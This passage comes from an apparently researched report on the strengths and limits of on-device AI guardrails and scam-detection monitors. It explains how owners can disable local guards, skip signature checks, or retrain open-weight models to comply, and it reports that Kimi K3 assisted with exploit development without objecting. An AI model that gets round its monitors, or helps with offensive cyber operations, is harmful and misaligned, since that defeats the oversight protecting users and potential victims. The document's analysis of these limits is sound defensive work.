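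Red Hat sells software for running AI models on an organisation's own servers, including guardrails. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, by Cyril and two Red Hat colleagues (2026), compares the company's guardrails with Jev, the commercial model that Kisielewicz and colleagues tested on web attacks. The comparison covers safety performance, cost and delay. Cyril and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between the flexibility of a language model that judges each case and the reliability and portability of traditional guardrails. Because Red Hat sells one of the products tested, a buyer should repeat the comparison on its own requests and hardware.

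A buyer who already owns the server spends little extra money on each check but loses some of the server's capacity. If each check occupies the GPU for a tenth of a second and staff send 20,000 requests in an eight-hour day, the guard takes about 2,000 seconds, or 7% of the GPU's working day. That loss matters little on a quiet server, but more if staff already have to queue.

### What an owner can remove

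Suppose a laptop runs an open model behind a guard. When the guard outputs "unsafe", a few lines of code turn that verdict into a refusal. Without any knowledge of machine learning, the laptop's owner can delete those lines or load the same model file into another program without a guard. The phone app is even easier to disable, since the phone's owner can withdraw the app's permissions in the settings.

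A local monitor can therefore protect a willing user from hostile content and from the model's own mistakes, but it cannot by itself restrain an owner who wants the harmful output. Most of the designs in earlier sections are useful only when the owner wants the protection. For example, MobileGrail stops an agent from paying the wrong person, so the owner has good reason to leave it running.

A scammer who has won a victim's trust can ask the victim to switch off the warning app, much as fraudsters coach people on what to tell their bank. A waiting period before the app switches off would give the victim time to reconsider, but it would annoy everyone else. On a child's phone or a company laptop, the person using the device often lacks the password needed to remove the monitor, so the monitor can be somewhat effective even if that person wants it off.

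### Signed software, protected hardware and server checks

Signing the program and the guard's weights makes tampering harder. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of these files, and signs it with a private key. At start-up, the device recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and refuses to load a file that has changed. At an assumed 1 gigabyte a second, a phone could check Meta's 440-megabyte guard in under half a second, and it would need to do so only when the guard loads.

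The protection depends on the software that checks the signature. Owners of most PCs and some Android phones can replace the operating system with one that skips the check. A signature also doesn't stop the owner from running an unmonitored model in a separate program.

Many processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the ordinary operating system can't read or change. The owner can't easily alter a monitor that runs there, but can stop sending it anything to check. To prevent this, the developer has to encrypt the task model's weights and let only the protected area decrypt them, so that the model can't run without its monitor. Both models then have to fit in the protected memory, which may be much smaller than the device's total, and they may lose access to the GPU or NPU. Security researchers have extracted secrets from several trusted execution environments,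 for example by measuring timing or power use. If the model's weights are already public, encrypting them doesn't help, because the owner can run an unencrypted copy without the monitor.

A server can also check a device's software through remote attestation. The device's hardware signs a report of the software it has started, and the server refuses service unless the report matches an approved version. A bank, for example, could reject transfers from a payment agent whose monitor is missing. Attestation needs a connection, adds a delay and gives the server information about the device. It also locks out people who replaced their operating system for harmless reasons.

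A server that requires attestation can withhold only what it supplies, such as a transfer or an account. Someone who wants harmful text from a model already on a laptop doesn't need anything from a server. Attestation therefore suits agents that act through online services much better than it suits offline chatbots.

All these locks also take control away from honest owners. Running the guardrail in protected hardware would not make the snooker developer's problem any easier to solve, and a clinic whose guard blocked ordinary medical questions would have to wait for the supplier to fix it.

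### Removing the ability from the model

A developer can also reduce what the task model knows about a dangerous subject. One way is to leave material about that subject, such as descriptions of cyberattacks, out of the training data.

Leaving material out of a model's training data takes no memory or processor time when the model runs, and deleting a guard doesn't undo it. But a model that is good at programming and reasoning can probably work out some of what the missing material would have taught it.

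The alternative is to train the model to refuse, but its refusals may be weak or missing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without objecting. Even good refusals would offer weak protection if anyone can download the model's weights, because an owner can retrain it to comply. Adding knowledge the model lacks is harder because the owner first has to collect the material. But much writing on hacking is public, and the owner can also paste the relevant pages into the prompt.

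Kimi K3 is far too large for a phone or laptop. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so its weights would take about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. A small open model is much easier for its owner to run and retrain, so its refusals are an even weaker barrier.

Removing knowledge also protects against only some dangers. An agent needs no dangerous knowledge to pay the wrong Daniel or follow instructions planted in an email. The clinic's security staff might also want a model that understands attacks so it can help them fix weaknesses.

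### Updates and older devices

Scammers change their methods, so a monitor that never changes gets worse. Siew reports that the Singapore model will be trained continuously for this reason. Each improvement helps only the phones that install it. Suppose an update raises recall on a new kind of scam from 20% to 80%, and 60% of phones install it. Average recall across all the phones is then 56%, but it remains 20% on those without the update.

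Older phones may be unable to run the new version. The scam detector needs Android 12 and at least 6 gigabytes of memory, and Pango recommends 8 gigabytes or more. Owners of older or cheaper phones get the lighter mode or no scam detection. A developer who wants to cover these phones must also maintain a smaller model with its own tests and threshold.

A monitor can be unavailable on a device that has the hardware to run it. Google's *Use Scam Detection* describes a feature that checks phone calls on the device. It works on the Pixel 6 and later in the United States, but requires a Pixel 9 or later in twelve other countries, including Singapore. A Pixel 8 can evidently run the feature, but its owner can't use it in those twelve countries. Google doesn't explain the difference on the page, though the reason might be language, local testing or the law. The owner must also be in a listed country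 and have a SIM card from one.

### Private use and missed cases

Developers need to know what a monitor missed to improve it, but when people use it privately, developers can't see those cases. The scam detector's optional analytics cover only the patterns it detects, so its developers learn of a missed scam only if the user recognises and reports it. Google has a similar limit. It told The Stack that it refines its models using only messages flagged by users (*Google's anti scam AI will analyse your texts and calls*). Users are probably least likely to report the most convincing scams.

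Reviewing random messages to find missed cases would be very intrusive. If 10 in every 10,000 messages are scams and the monitor catches 9 of them, reviewers would have to read about a million private messages to find 100 scams that it missed.

Singapore's older anti-scam app, ScamShield, gave users less privacy. An earlier version automatically reported detected scam messages to the authorities (ScamShield, *How it works*), and it asked users to report any it had missed. Developers can learn a lot about false alarms and current tactics from automatic reports, but these don't reveal missed scams either. GovTech may build the new detector's abilities into the existing app, according to *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications to flag suspicious conversations* (Wong, 2026). It would then have to decide which reporting rule applies.

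Logs that stay on the phone could partly solve this problem. According to Pango's *How long are scanned messages saved on my phone?*, the new app keeps scanned messages for 7, 14 or 28 days, as the user chooses, and then deletes them. An updated monitor could rescan these messages overnight while the phone charges. If it flagged a message that the old version had cleared, the phone could ask the user whether the message was a scam and, with permission, send the developers only a count of the answers. The developers would then learn about some of the scams the old version missed without reading anyone's messages, but they would not learn about scams that both versions missed.

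Anyone who unlocks the phone may be able to read a local log, which could also preserve a message after the sender has deleted the original. On a clinic's server, a log of flagged and cleared requests would let the administrator measure recall properly, but it would also create a second collection of patient records and list what each staff member had asked.
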